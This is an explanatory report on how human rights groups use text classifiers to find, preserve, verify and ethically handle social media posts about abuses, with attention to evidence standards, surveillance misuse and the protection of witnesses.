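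Price and Ball were more pessimistic, writing in 2014 that better technology cannot solve bias and tends to amplify it. They added that some of the most biased datasets they had studied came from automated or partly automated collection, but they did not name the datasets. Today's language models did not exist then, but their argument doesn't depend on how well the software interprets text, as the figures for Darsa show.

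A perfect classifier would improve the group's annual list from 40 shellings and 19 disappearances to about 50 and 38, but the list would still show more shellings than disappearances. If the developers made the classifier perfect only for shelling, for which they probably have the most training examples, the list would show about 50 shellings and 19 disappearances. Overall recall would rise, but the list would give a more misleading picture of the violence.

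Starting or stopping a tool can create a false trend, as can changing its model. If the Rio analysts' extra contacts led them to record more shootings, the tool would account for part of any rise in mid-2023, and its loss for part of any fall after March 2024. A group should therefore note in its database when its keywords, software or access to a platform changed.

To estimate what is missing, Price and Ball favour multiple systems estimation, a method ecologists developed to count animals. It compares separate lists of the same population. Suppose a group uses social media posts to list 200 people who were killed, a hospital lists 150, and 50 names appear on both. The group's list includes a third of the hospital's names. If it also includes a third of all deaths, the total is 600. The two lists together contain 300 different people, so another 300 are on neither.

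The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If relatives of people who died in hospital were especially likely to post, the lists might share 100 names instead of 50, and the estimate would drop to 300 even though the true number was still 600. Statisticians use three or more lists to detect and adjust for such links. They also need enough detail to match people across lists, and a post such as "nine dead at the bakery" doesn't include any names.

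## How does a flagged post become a reliable record?

Most posts lack the details that statisticians need to match victims across lists. The resident of Darsa who wrote that soldiers "took my cousin and four other men from our street" did not name the town or the men, and "before dawn" could mean that morning or the one before. After a classifier flags such a post, someone has to save it, find other posts about the same raid, work out the place and date, compare the sources and decide how much to believe. The analysts in Rio said checking reports took them even longer than finding them.

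### Saving a copy

The Darsa post could be gone by the afternoon if the writer gets scared and deletes it or the platform removes it. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, advises investigators in its *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* to save material that is likely to disappear, even if they haven't finished checking it. For use in court, they need at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. OHCHR also recommends saving the relevant comments and profile details, the collector's name, the time of collection and a hash value.

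A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. If the analyst records the hash on the day of collection, anyone can compute it again years later and see whether the file has changed. The hash doesn't show whether someone altered the text before computing it, so the page code and the record of who made the copy still matter.

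From then on the group needs a chain of custody, a dated log of everyone who has held the file and what they did with it. Analysts translate and annotate a working copy and leave the original unchanged. OHCHR repeats the usual technical advice to keep three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, has its own technical rules. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, a file for the ICC must come with its chain of custody in date order, the identity of the source and details of the original author.

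A monitoring group needs to store much more than a post's text and classifier score to make a reliable record. OHCHR says that groups using automated tools should also record the tools' names and versions and whatever they entered into them. For a classifier, that would include the keyword list, the prompt and the cut-off score.

OHCHR also warns investigators not to collect more than they need. If a classifier's precision is 19%, about four out of five saved pages will belong to people who did not report a violation. A group could copy every flagged post automatically and then delete the ones its analysts reject, following a written policy and logging each deletion. But it could not recheck the rejected posts if its definition of a violation changed.

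Archivists at the Center for Urban History in Lviv saved far more than they could check. According to *Telegram Archive of the War* (Avramenko, Serbulov and colleagues, 2024), they began downloading Telegram channels and chats on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They had no experience of archiving social media, and a permanent team of four did most of the work by hand with the export function in Telegram's desktop program. By February 2024 they had 27.8 terabytes from 1,048 channels, 1,651 chats and 12 chatbots. They had stopped the main collection in June 2023 because they lacked storage and needed time to process the material.

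Because the archivists saved whole conversations, later readers can see each message in context. In a chat for buying and selling goods in the town of Oleshky, messages about flooding replaced the advertisements after the 2023 explosion at the Kakhovka hydroelectric plant. A classifier run only on news channels would have missed those messages. The archivists also deliberately saved Russian propaganda channels, so a message's presence in the archive is not evidence that it is true.

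An organisation has to keep that distinction in its database too. HURIDOCS, which builds documentation software for human rights groups, ran a workshop on this at an Amnesty summit in October 2026. Gómez (2026), in *Building OSINT evidence databases*, recommends separately storing the source, the information recorded about it and the claims it may support. (OSINT is short for open-source intelligence.) For Darsa, the source is the saved post, the information about it includes the time of capture, and the claim is that soldiers detained five men. If there turn out to have been six, the analyst can correct the claim without changing the saved post.

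### Five posts about one raid

By evening, the group might have four more posts. One, from another account, copies the original post word for word. A second writer says that soldiers took six people from Mill Street, two of them boys. A local news channel reports "five detained in Darsa". A post from a nearby village mentions three missing men.

Software easily finds copied posts, and it can suggest other matches by comparing wording, dates and place names. It cannot reliably tell whether a post that counts five men and another that counts six describe the same raid or accurately describe two different ones. An analyst who merges reports too readily will lose a raid from the record, while one who merges too cautiously will count the same men twice.

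The news channel is a different problem, because its editor may have taken the story from the first post. OHCHR calls this circular reporting. It is easy to miss on Telegram, where channels such as Trukha publish readers' material within hours or even minutes of an event, and several channels may be repeating the same reader.

To roughly estimate the odds that the raid happened, the analyst takes the odds before seeing the post, multiplies them by how likely such a post is if there was a raid, and divides by how likely it is if there wasn't.

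new odds = old odds × (chance of the post if true / chance of the post if false)

Suppose the analyst starts at even odds that a raid happened, and a post like this is three times as likely to appear if it did as if it didn't. One post raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Three posts by people who learned of the raid separately raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96%, while three copies of one post raise them only to 3 to 1.

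### Place, date and contradiction

The *Berkeley Protocol* divides verification into three parts: the source, the digital file and the content. Many of its methods were designed for pictures. An investigator can match a building in a photograph to a map, or estimate the time of day from the length of a shadow. Neither method works on the Darsa post, which has no buildings or shadows in it.

With a text post, the analyst can still read the account's earlier posts to see whether the writer seems to live in Darsa, and look for connections to an army or a political group. According to OHCHR, specific claims are easier to prove or disprove than vague ones, and accounts written close to the event tend to be more reliable than later ones. Small details can help, such as a power cut that other residents also mentioned. If the writer is anonymous, an investigator can authenticate the post in other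 ways.

The platform's timestamp gives the time of posting, which may be well after the event. Avramenko and colleagues note that people in Ukraine are not allowed to publish details of the results of Russian missile attacks before officials have reported them. Some posts about a strike may therefore appear late and all at once, and repeat the official account.

An old post can also resurface as new. Researchers at the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates abuses using online material, run a reverse image search on pictures and videos before adding them to their database, to check whether they have appeared before. For text, analysts can search for an earlier copy of the same words, but this fails if someone has paraphrased or translated them. Even the earliest copy they find may not be the original, which could have been in a private chat.

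The group should also search the unflagged posts, by place and date, for any that contradict the report. When a false report of violence in Garissa reached Ushahidi in 2008, people wrote in within hours to say that nothing had happened. A classifier for reports of violations should label those replies "no", so analysts who read only flagged posts would see the false report and miss the denials.

The next step is often to speak to someone. A specialist interviewed for Context's *Ukraine conflict* said that online material can help to find victims and witnesses, and that images and videos can be direct evidence if an investigator can establish where or when they were made. Text posts are mostly useful for finding people. If an analyst contacts the writer of a post, the answer is not open-source information under the *Berkeley Protocol*. This excludes the answers to the replies that Fogo Cruzado's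 analysts routinely send in Rio.

### Posts written to deceive

An army can publish true and false claims through the same channel. A propagandist who invents an atrocity has every reason to name the town, the number of dead and the culprit, and classifiers find such detailed posts most easily. A frightened resident may write only that a son has not called. The training data for some versions of Nemkova and colleagues' classifier even included fictional reports generated by ChatGPT.

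Investigators could once be fairly confident in an account with years of ordinary posts because few people would go to the trouble of faking them. Rewald, Simon and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* that this check has lost much of its value, because generative AI can now easily produce invented people with consistent histories. Their article is a warning from specialists in digital evidence and does not count how often such accounts have misled investigators.

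Someone who runs 20 invented accounts can publish 20 reports of a raid almost as easily as one. Once an analyst takes that possibility seriously, each extra post has a ratio close to 1 in the calculation above and barely changes the odds that the raid happened. New accounts, identical phrases and posts published in the same minute can reveal a careless operation, but an operator can use a language model to vary the wording and the timing.

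The more dependable check is to find a source that the suspected deceiver doesn't control, such as a hospital register, a lawyer with a list of detainees or a relative whom a trusted local partner knows. This takes hours, so many invented reports can do damage even if the group believes none of them. If each check takes two hours, 20 false reports use up one person's working week.

Suspicion can do harm too. Rewald and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the benefit perpetrators gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They also worry that practitioners will demand so much corroboration that they leave good evidence unused. A market bombing will usually have enough witnesses to meet a strict standard, so a group that deletes every uncorroborated report would mostly delete cases like a disappearance known only to one family. Keeping the Darsa post, clearly marked as a lead, has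 very little downside.

Judges at the ICC seem less worried. For *New evidence, new challenges*, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed 12 of them, one recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The judges did not see AI as a major threat to the use of evidence that ordinary people record on their own devices, though they wanted more training. Ten mentioned video when defining such evidence and only two mentioned text, so their confidence may not extend to written posts.

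### Who did it, and was it unlawful?

"Soldiers" in the Darsa post could mean the army, a militia in similar uniforms or a foreign force. An analyst can find out who controls the street and which units have a base nearby, and ask witnesses about vehicles and badges. Until the group is identified, the record should keep the writer's word, "soldiers".

When a flagged post contains harmful speech, investigators need to establish who wrote it. McDermott and colleagues report that in its 2025 judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona, the ICC would not attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent them. A classifier can find a call to poison people from the eastern quarter, but the account name alone does not prove who wrote it.

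Attacks are harder to judge from posts, because posts describe the result, while the legality of an attack depends largely on the decision to launch it. Soldiers who hit a bakery may have been aiming at an ammunition truck next to it. To judge whether the attack was disproportionate, a court has to compare the civilian harm the attackers expected with the military advantage they expected, given what they knew at the time. The death toll does not settle this, because an unlawful attack can kill few people and a lawful one can go wrong and kill many.

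*Open-Source Evidence & the Laws of War*, by the Global Legal Action Network, a group of lawyers who bring human rights cases, calls this assessment notoriously difficult because outsiders typically make it without the attackers' classified information. Open-source material can still help. Satellite images might show that no military vehicles were near the bakery, and records of earlier strikes might show that the same force had hit several other bakeries.

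Nothing justifies torture or the execution of prisoners, so in these cases an investigator needs no such comparison and mainly has to prove that the act happened. The Darsa raid is less clear, because armies may sometimes detain people lawfully and "nobody will say where they are" might reflect a few hours of confusion. If the barracks still denies holding the men a week later and a neighbour saw them taken inside, the raid looks much more like an enforced disappearance.

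### Leads, confirmed and verified

The answers to these questions come at different times, and a single label for the whole event would hide that. After a week, the Darsa record might look like this.

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men took people from a street in Darsa | Two separate posts and an interview with one family | Verified |
| They took five people | Five in one post, six in another | Unresolved |
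| The armed men were from the army | Both writers mention soldiers, but neither names a unit | Probable |
| The authorities are hiding the men | A lawyer could not find them on any list of detainees | Lead |

Violations Watch's *OSINT for Human Rights* is a public log that gives each incident one label. Its staff follow news and social media in several conflicts and update the log every morning. They have reports in Arabic, Persian, French and Spanish translated. Everything is then screened for breaches of human rights, humanitarian or criminal law, and the log leaves out ordinary crime, politics and attacks on combatants. Reports of the same event go into one permanently numbered entry, and later reports and corrections are added to it. Violations Watch has not explained in its method notes whether people or software do the screening.

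An entry begins as a "lead", a report that has passed the screening but that nobody has checked independently. It becomes "confirmed" when an analyst reviews it and judges that it describes a real event with the details as given. It is "verified" when an analyst has checked the event independently, for example by locating footage or comparing separate sources. The site shows a running figure for the share that analysts have confirmed over the past 28 days. Violations Watch warns that most entries are unverified leads, so the share must be below half.

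"Confirmed" is the hardest of the three labels to interpret. If the analyst has not checked the event independently, it isn't clear how they know it happened. A newspaper that cites "a confirmed incident" may be relying on one analyst's reading of a single report.

Violations Watch labels claims by state media and by parties to a conflict, and such claims never raise an incident's priority on their own. But priority also depends partly on the number of sources, which favours large events and could give copied reports undue weight. If a report names neither a town nor a region, the map places the incident at the centre of the country, which may be uninhabited. A record should therefore include how precise its location is.

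When an analyst finds that a report was wrong, Violations Watch updates the entry and records the change in a public history. The log of corrections was still empty when Violations Watch last reviewed its coverage notes in November 2026. That could mean the work was careful or that few people had checked it.

### Rules for evidence that software found

The *Berkeley Protocol* dates from 2020, before people could use chatbots to label posts. Its one warning about language-processing software is that investigators must be aware of the risk of bias. Rewald and colleagues propose more detailed principles. They developed these after the Starling Lab (2025), a research group that works on the authenticity of digital records, and the Fénix Foundation brought experts together in The Hague. Rewald and colleagues call a post "AI-surfaced" evidence when a person wrote it and a classifier picked it out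 for investigators.

Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gave a post a score of 0.91 rather than 0.41. The proposed standard is therefore "explainable enough", which means that the group keeps an audit trail of its tools so that others can repeat the process as far as possible. This is easier when the group runs the model in-house. These proposed principles do not bind any court.

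The ICC receives far more material than people can read. By October 2024, its online portal had taken in 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files, according to Contrario ICL's *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (2026). The court uses AI to find patterns, translate and transcribe. The article's main criticism is that these tools organise evidence without authenticating it, and it argues that the court should adopt formal standards for authentication.

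The ICC prosecutor has since published a policy on crimes committed by digital means. The American Society of International Law summarises it as a commitment to improve the office's technical capacity for handling digital evidence. In its *Position Paper* on the 2025 draft, a working group of the ICC Bar Association criticised the lack of clear guidance on AI-generated evidence and asked the prosecutor to disclose the algorithms that select evidence. Their concern makes sense in the Darsa case, where a defence lawyer would want to know about any rejected post that contradicted the accusation.

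A monitoring group might wait years to learn whether its records were good enough for the International Criminal Court (ICC). McDermott and colleagues explain that ICC judges let the parties submit evidence and consider its admissibility only at the end of the trial. One hint comes from the 2024 judgment in the Al Hassan case, where the judges put considerable weight on independent corroboration when they assessed journalists' videos.

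### What does the reviewer add?

Software now helps with nearly every step, but people still make the decisions that determine what the record contains.

| Step | Software can | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Copy the page, compute the hash and log the time | What to keep |
| Grouping | Find copies and suggest related posts | Whether differing accounts describe one event |
| Place and date | Translate, extract names and search for earlier copies | Which street and which morning |
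| Cross-checking | Retrieve related posts and news | Whether the sources are independent |
| Responsibility | Suggest which laws might apply | Who was responsible and how sure to be |

Human review is a safeguard only if people make their decisions independently of the classifier. Rewald and colleagues warn that fact-finders may defer to AI-affected evidence because the technology seems sophisticated, though they do not measure this risk. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 flagged posts are real reports and an analyst accepts all 40. Without seeing any scores, the analyst might also wrongly accept six of the 60 false alarms, so 87% of the accepted posts would be real reports. If the analyst saw a score of 0.91 beside each post and accepted 18 false alarms, that share would fall to 69%. If the monitoring group then used the analyst's decisions as training labels, it would pass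 the mistakes on to the next version of the classifier.

Hiding the score may not be enough, since an analyst who knows that every post in the queue was flagged already expects to find reports, as the expert in the Iraqi field test may have done. A monitoring group can test its reviewers by mixing some posts the classifier rejected into the queue, then showing the scores for a random half of the posts and hiding them for the rest. If analysts accept noticeably more posts when they can see high scores, the scores are influencing them. That influence may be helpful, because a good classifier can draw attention to a report that a tired reader would have skipped. To find out whether the scores make the analysts' decisions better or worse, the group has to investigate a sample of the accepted posts from each half.

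The usual reply to such worries is that monitoring without AI is worse. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, in *AI for Human Rights Monitoring* (2025), points to AI's ability to analyse far more material than people can. In the earlier worked example, 2% of posts are reports, so an analyst who reads 1,000 posts at random will find about 20, while one who reads 1,000 flagged posts at 19% precision will find about 190. Even a reviewer who trusts the machine too much would find far more leads among flagged posts than by reading at random.

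The argument is convincing for finding leads but much weaker for deciding what happened, because flagging 190 reports instead of 20 doesn't give anyone more time to telephone families and lawyers. A group that can check only 20 still has to choose which 170 to leave unchecked. If it always checks the reports the classifier scores highest, those scores determine which reports are checked as well as which are flagged.

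## Who can be harmed, and what protects them?

A list of flagged posts is also a list of people who say they have seen a crime. The soldiers who took five men from a street in Darsa could use it as easily as an investigator could, so a monitoring group has to consider who else might read its files. It also has to consider the risk to people who never posted anything, such as the five men.

### Witnesses

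The resident who wrote about the raid took a risk by posting. A group adds to that risk if it keeps the post in a database that someone could steal or seize, marks the event on a map of a small place, or quotes the post in a report.

Quoting a post can reveal who wrote it. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) took medical research articles that quoted people's tweets and searched online for the quoted words. The search led to the writer 84% of the time. Translating or paraphrasing a post makes this search much harder, but it doesn't hide the writer from someone who was there. If the post describes a raid, the soldiers know which street they raided and whom they took, so a report that mentions "a cousin of one of the men" gives them a short list of suspects.

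*An NLP-Powered Human Rights Monitoring Platform*, a paper by the developers of Ceasefire Iraq, notes that media activists who recorded the bombing of their own neighbourhoods in Syria suffered high rates of death and injury. There appears to be no published case of someone suffering reprisals because a classifier flagged their post. That risk is inferred from how dangerous it is to be known as a witness and how easy witnesses are to find. Such a case would be hard to detect, since people who suffer reprisals seldom learn how the perpetrators found them.

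### Victims and people accused

Someone who posts about a raid may name a detained cousin who did not choose to appear in the post. Publishing his name might help his family find him, or it might anger the people holding him. A neighbour may post that soldiers raped a woman who has not told her own family. Software can also attach the wrong name to an event. Ran and colleagues' model was poor at extracting victims' names, so a group that published such output unchecked could report a living person as dead. This risk is also inferred, from the model's error rate rather than from a known case.

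A well-known wrongful accusation on social media involved no classifier. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users comparing photographs named a missing student as a suspect. He had nothing to do with the attack, and strangers abused his family, who were still looking for him.

A classifier could also spread false accusations. Nobody appears to have checked the tweets on Ceasefire Iraq's public page, such as the one about the federal police in Mosul, and about a fifth of the flagged tweets in the field test were false alarms. A police force can issue a denial, but an officer named in a tweet may first hear of it from an angry crowd. A group can avoid most of this harm by withholding individuals' names until it has verified the event.

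### Analysts

Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014) surveyed 116 journalists who handled violent images and videos sent in by the public. The more often journalists saw such material, the more anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress they reported, and the more they drank. The length of each session mattered much less. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Text may well be less distressing than video, so the size of the risk to people who read only text posts is a guess.

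A classifier spares analysts a lot of reading, but a larger share of the posts they still read describe abuse. In the earlier worked example, an analyst who reads as many posts as before will read almost ten times as many accounts of killing and torture. A single survey can't prove that frequent exposure causes the symptoms, but if it does, concentrating this work on fewer days would be better than giving everyone a little every day. Groups can also hide images until an analyst clicks on them and let analysts refuse certain subjects.

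### Does a public post need its author's consent?

Investigators normally ask the people they interview for informed consent, but they seldom ask the people whose public posts they use. Impunity Watch (2025) mapped more than 40 projects that use AI and related technology to document and remember atrocities, and found no shared ethical standards.

The public-interest argument for reusing posts without asking is strong in some cases. A general who boasts of burning a village should not be able to stop others from using the post. Many witnesses post because they want strangers to know what happened. Some are dead or in prison, and a message from a foreign organisation could expose a witness if the police search their phone.

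The "do no harm" argument starts from the fact that people write for the audience they have in mind. A resident with 200 followers may be warning neighbours, and putting the warning on a public map changes who reads it. Families also have an interest in who controls the record. *Towards New Norms for Data Commons and Community-Led Transitional Justice in Syria* (McManus) calls it "extractivist" to leave data on more than 100,000 disappeared Syrians to UN bodies and foreign organisations. The public interest also depends on the work doing some good, and *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI* (Bouchebel, 2026) judges that AI in this field still raises more questions than it provides results and support for victims.

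The two sides disagree more about publishing a post than about collecting it. Keeping a copy on a restricted drive exposes the writer slightly, but quoting the post in a report can identify them to anyone who reads it. It therefore seems reasonable to collect posts without consent, to ask before publishing anything that could identify a private person, and to leave out identifying details if asking would be dangerous. Officials and commanders who post about their own conduct have a much weaker claim to this protection.

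### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to groups based in the EU even when the people they monitor live elsewhere. A group needs a legal basis for handling any personal data, including data in public posts. One such basis is a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The regulation bans processing data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies.

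One exception covers sensitive data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning the person the data are about. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that this applies only if the person clearly and deliberately chose to make the data accessible to the general public. In 2024 it held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising.

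If the Darsa resident writes "they took my cousin because he belongs to the opposition", the exception may cover the resident's own opinions, but it can't cover the cousin's, so the group would need another exception for those. The GDPR has one for legal claims, and others for substantial public interest, research and archiving, which depend on EU or national law and on safeguards. Accusations are further restricted, because private bodies may process data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it. Countries may also exempt journalism from many of these rules, and do so to different degrees.

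A European group can usually find a lawful way to use public posts as evidence, but it has to be able to explain its choice. The regulation does not protect the Darsa resident from their own government.

### A classifier for finding collaborators

Governments can search public posts for people as well as for events. In *Information system for collaborationists messages and accounts classification in social networks*, Vysotska, Yakovlieva and colleagues describe software for identifying Ukrainians who support the Russian occupation. They want it to help police open cases and secure convictions because, they write, collaborators tell Russian forces where to find former soldiers and supporters of Ukraine, who then disappear into "basements".

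They began with a program that sorts Telegram messages into pro-Ukrainian, neutral and collaborationist. It averages the results of two simple methods, one based on words and the other on short strings of letters. The second handles slang and misspelling better. The team labelled about 12,900 messages by hand, but 10,862 of them came from one person. As in the Rio project, an early version then labelled another 88,864 messages, and the team trained the final version on a combined set of 141,357.

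The final version reached 94% accuracy, but people had individually labelled only about one in 11 of the messages it was tested on. The other labels came from the early version or from the team labelling a whole chat at once, as when it marked everything from one patriotic chat as pro-Ukrainian. The 94% therefore largely measures agreement with the early version and with these whole-chat labels.

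The team then ran the message classifier on 372,940 messages by 927 members of pro-Russian groups and labelled a member a collaborator if the classifier had flagged at least 0.6% of their messages. Using this threshold, the team labelled 717 of the 927 members as collaborators.

The 0.6% threshold is lower than the program's false alarm rate, which was 1.1% in the team's test (249 of the 22,433 messages not labelled collaborationist). If errors fall at random at that rate, someone who had written 100 harmless messages would have a 67% chance of being labelled a collaborator, because a single false alarm would put them over the threshold. After 1,000 harmless messages, the chance would be about 96%. The error rate in these groups may have been different, but the team does not report checking the 717 accounts by hand.

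It then trained another program to recognise such accounts from their combined messages. Most of the examples of innocent people were 900 members of the patriotic chat. On 366 test accounts, the program found 142 of 144 supposed collaborators and wrongly flagged 29 of the other 222. At those error rates, in a town where 20 of every 1,000 residents were collaborators, it would flag about 148 of every 1,000, of whom about 128 would be innocent.

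The comparison with the violation classifier by Nemkova and colleagues shows how similar the ingredients are.

| | Violation classifier | Collaborator classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Telegram channels, mostly news | Telegram groups where residents talk |
| What it labels | A sentence | A person's account |
| Human labels | 15,693 sentences from 95 channels | About 12,900 messages, mostly by one person |
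| Method | Neural language model, with reworded examples | Word and letter counts, with machine-made labels |
| What follows a flag | An analyst checks the event | Police may investigate the writer |
| Cost of a false alarm | A few seconds of reading | Suspicion of a crime |

Ukraine made collaboration a specific crime in March 2022, and a conviction can lead to prison. Vysotska and colleagues acknowledge that false positives can have serious social consequences, and they propose that experts review uncertain cases. But a reviewer who sees that the software has labelled someone a collaborator is biased toward agreeing. The person may also never learn why the police became interested in them.

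The team blames the 29 errors mainly on angry language, since patriots insult the enemy in much the same words as propagandists. "Putin", "Russia", "NATO" and "fascists" all counted towards the collaborator label, while "hello", "thank you" and "weather" counted against it. A resident describing abuses by Russian soldiers would probably use several words from the first list, so the program might well label that witness a collaborator.

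The paper also tests four Twitter accounts and prints their handles. One user posted mostly harmless remarks about mornings in a village and mentioned a coming trip to Moscow. The program gave that account a 78% probability of being a collaborator's, and the team counted this as correct, suggesting that harmless posts may be a disguise. By that reasoning, ordinary posts could not clear anyone. The tables also have "Yes" in the "Collaborator" row for all four accounts, including Elon Musk's, although the program had cleared two of them. Readers might not notice such a mistake about someone less famous, such as a shopkeeper in Kherson.

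The Russian occupying authorities could also use the message classifier to find people who support Ukraine. It labelled 3,895 messages in the pro-Russian groups as pro-Ukrainian, and at least some of the groups cover the Kherson region, part of which Russia occupies. If the authorities obtained a list of those messages, they would have the names or accounts of the people the team set out to protect.

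### Screening visa holders in the United States

In March 2025 senior State Department officials told Axios about "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to the Axios report, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) puts the number of student visas reportedly revoked or terminated under the policy in 2025 in the thousands. No public count exists of how many of these cases began with software, and no error rate has been published. The United States has an estimated 1.5 million foreign students, so a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would wrongly flag 15,000 people.

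Three unions are challenging the surveillance in court. The UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government targets opinions, including criticism of Israel and of the United States. It cites reported training material for immigration officers in which a post reading "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" counts heavily against a green card application. The State Department has said that it revokes visas to protect Americans from people who commit "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate". The complaint contains one side's allegations in an unfinished case, but officials have themselves described the AI reviews.

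The unions also say that members have deleted accounts, made them private and stopped posting. If so, some people with relatives in Gaza may have stopped writing about what is happening to them, leaving monitoring groups with fewer posts to find.

Researchers may also be at risk. Bloomberg Government's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reports that the screening of skilled workers that began in December 2025 focused on people who had worked in areas such as misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. According to the law firm Fragomen, a court suspended a related policy in July 2026 that threatened foreigners' visas because of their work, but left the social media reviews in place.

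### How Ceasefire Iraq protected people

Ceasefire Iraq's developers expected that a government might try to seize the reports people sent in. Backups protect data from being destroyed but not from being read, so the developers designed the platform to keep as little data as possible where an attacker would look first.

If a woman in Mosul reports through the online form that militiamen beat her brother, the site encrypts the basic user information it stores. A trained reviewer removes names, places and other identifying details before anything appears on the public map.

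A second, more secure server frequently collects the full reports, and the first server then permanently deletes the personal and other critical information. The map still shows an incident of physical abuse, and the totals stay the same. The first server keeps no record of where the second one is, so someone who seized the first would not learn where to find the second.

Staff and partner organisations saw only what their role required, an approach known as least privilege. New users started with the lowest level of access, and each group could see its own reports. If the police forced a volunteer at one partner organisation to log in, the police would get that organisation's reports but not those of other organisations.

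Some weak points remain. A report is exposed on the first server until the second one collects it. The encryption helps little if the key is on the same machine. The second server holds everything, so security depends heavily on where it is and who runs it. A reviewer in London may also leave in a detail that seems harmless but identifies a family in Mosul.

For tweets, the developers stored only identification numbers, partly because Twitter's terms forbade them to keep or redistribute the text. When someone opened the page, the site used the numbers to fetch the tweets from Twitter, so tweets that their writers had deleted no longer appeared. The developers kept no personal information about Twitter users.

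A tweet's identification number leads straight to the account that posted it for as long as the tweet is online. The woman who reported a beating through the form chose to contact a human rights organisation, and a reviewer removed her details. Someone who only tweeted about the same beating had less protection, because the tweet could appear on the site's public page without their consent or any review. Showing flagged tweets only to analysts would have fixed this with almost no drawback.

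### When a writer deletes a post

Storing only tweets' ID numbers lets writers withdraw what they posted by deleting it, but it also lets evidence disappear. If the platform removes a tweet about a massacre, or an army forces the writer to delete it, the ID can no longer be used to retrieve it. Investigators who save a full copy with a hash value, as they would for a court, keep the evidence, but they also keep the words of someone who may have deleted them out of terror.

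Keeping only the hash value is no compromise, because nobody can reconstruct the post from it.

A better compromise is to decide separately whether to keep a post and whether to show it. The group displays and quotes a post only while it is online, but keeps a sealed copy in a restricted archive if the post may be evidence of a serious crime. If the post disappears, two people must agree before anyone opens the copy. On a fixed schedule, the group deletes posts that analysts reject. The GDPR can allow this approach, since its right to erasure has exceptions for legal claims and, under conditions, for archiving and research.

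A government can still demand or steal a sealed archive, so in some cases it may be right to delete the copy too. If a local partner learns that the writer is in custody and that the post described only a minor incident, the copy has little value as evidence and could do great harm. If the post is the only account of a mass killing, the copy should probably be kept. Where a trusted person can safely ask the writer whether to keep the copy, the writer's answer should usually decide.

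### Should researchers release their collections?

Researchers have good reasons to share posts. Nobody can check an accuracy figure or compare classifiers fairly without the test data. The Iraq project put its labelled Arabic tweets online for anyone to download, which spares other Arabic-speaking groups months of work.

A released collection also saves work for a security service by giving it thousands of labelled examples of how witnesses write, and perhaps their accounts as well. Vysotska and colleagues had to build their own data because no such collection existed. Their paper also publishes more detail than it needs to. A sample table prints what its heading describes as an author's ID, along with a link to the group and the exact times of five messages sent within about 12 minutes. The table exposes this person even though the program had labelled all five messages neutral.

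When researchers release only identification numbers, as on the Iraqi site, deleted posts drop out of the collection. At X's price in July 2026, fetching the 20,151 Iraqi tweets again would cost about $100. But the collection shrinks over time, and posts about violence are among the most likely to disappear. Two teams that test their classifiers a year apart would therefore use different posts, and the later team might be missing the hardest cases. Anyone can also still use the numbers to find the writers of posts that have not been deleted.

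Rewording posts, for instance by the back-translation that Nemkova and colleagues used to create training examples, would stop people from finding them by searching for the exact words. The reworded posts would still include the street, the date and the number of men, and rewording them enough to hide these details would make the posts less useful for testing.

The safest way to let other teams test classifiers on sensitive posts is for the group that holds the posts to run the classifiers itself and return only the scores. The group would need staff and computers for this, and other researchers would have to trust its labels, though it could let a few of them inspect a sample on site. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the posts come from a war that is still going on. The group could allow more access to older collections as the danger passes, but it should ask people from the place concerned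 whether it has.
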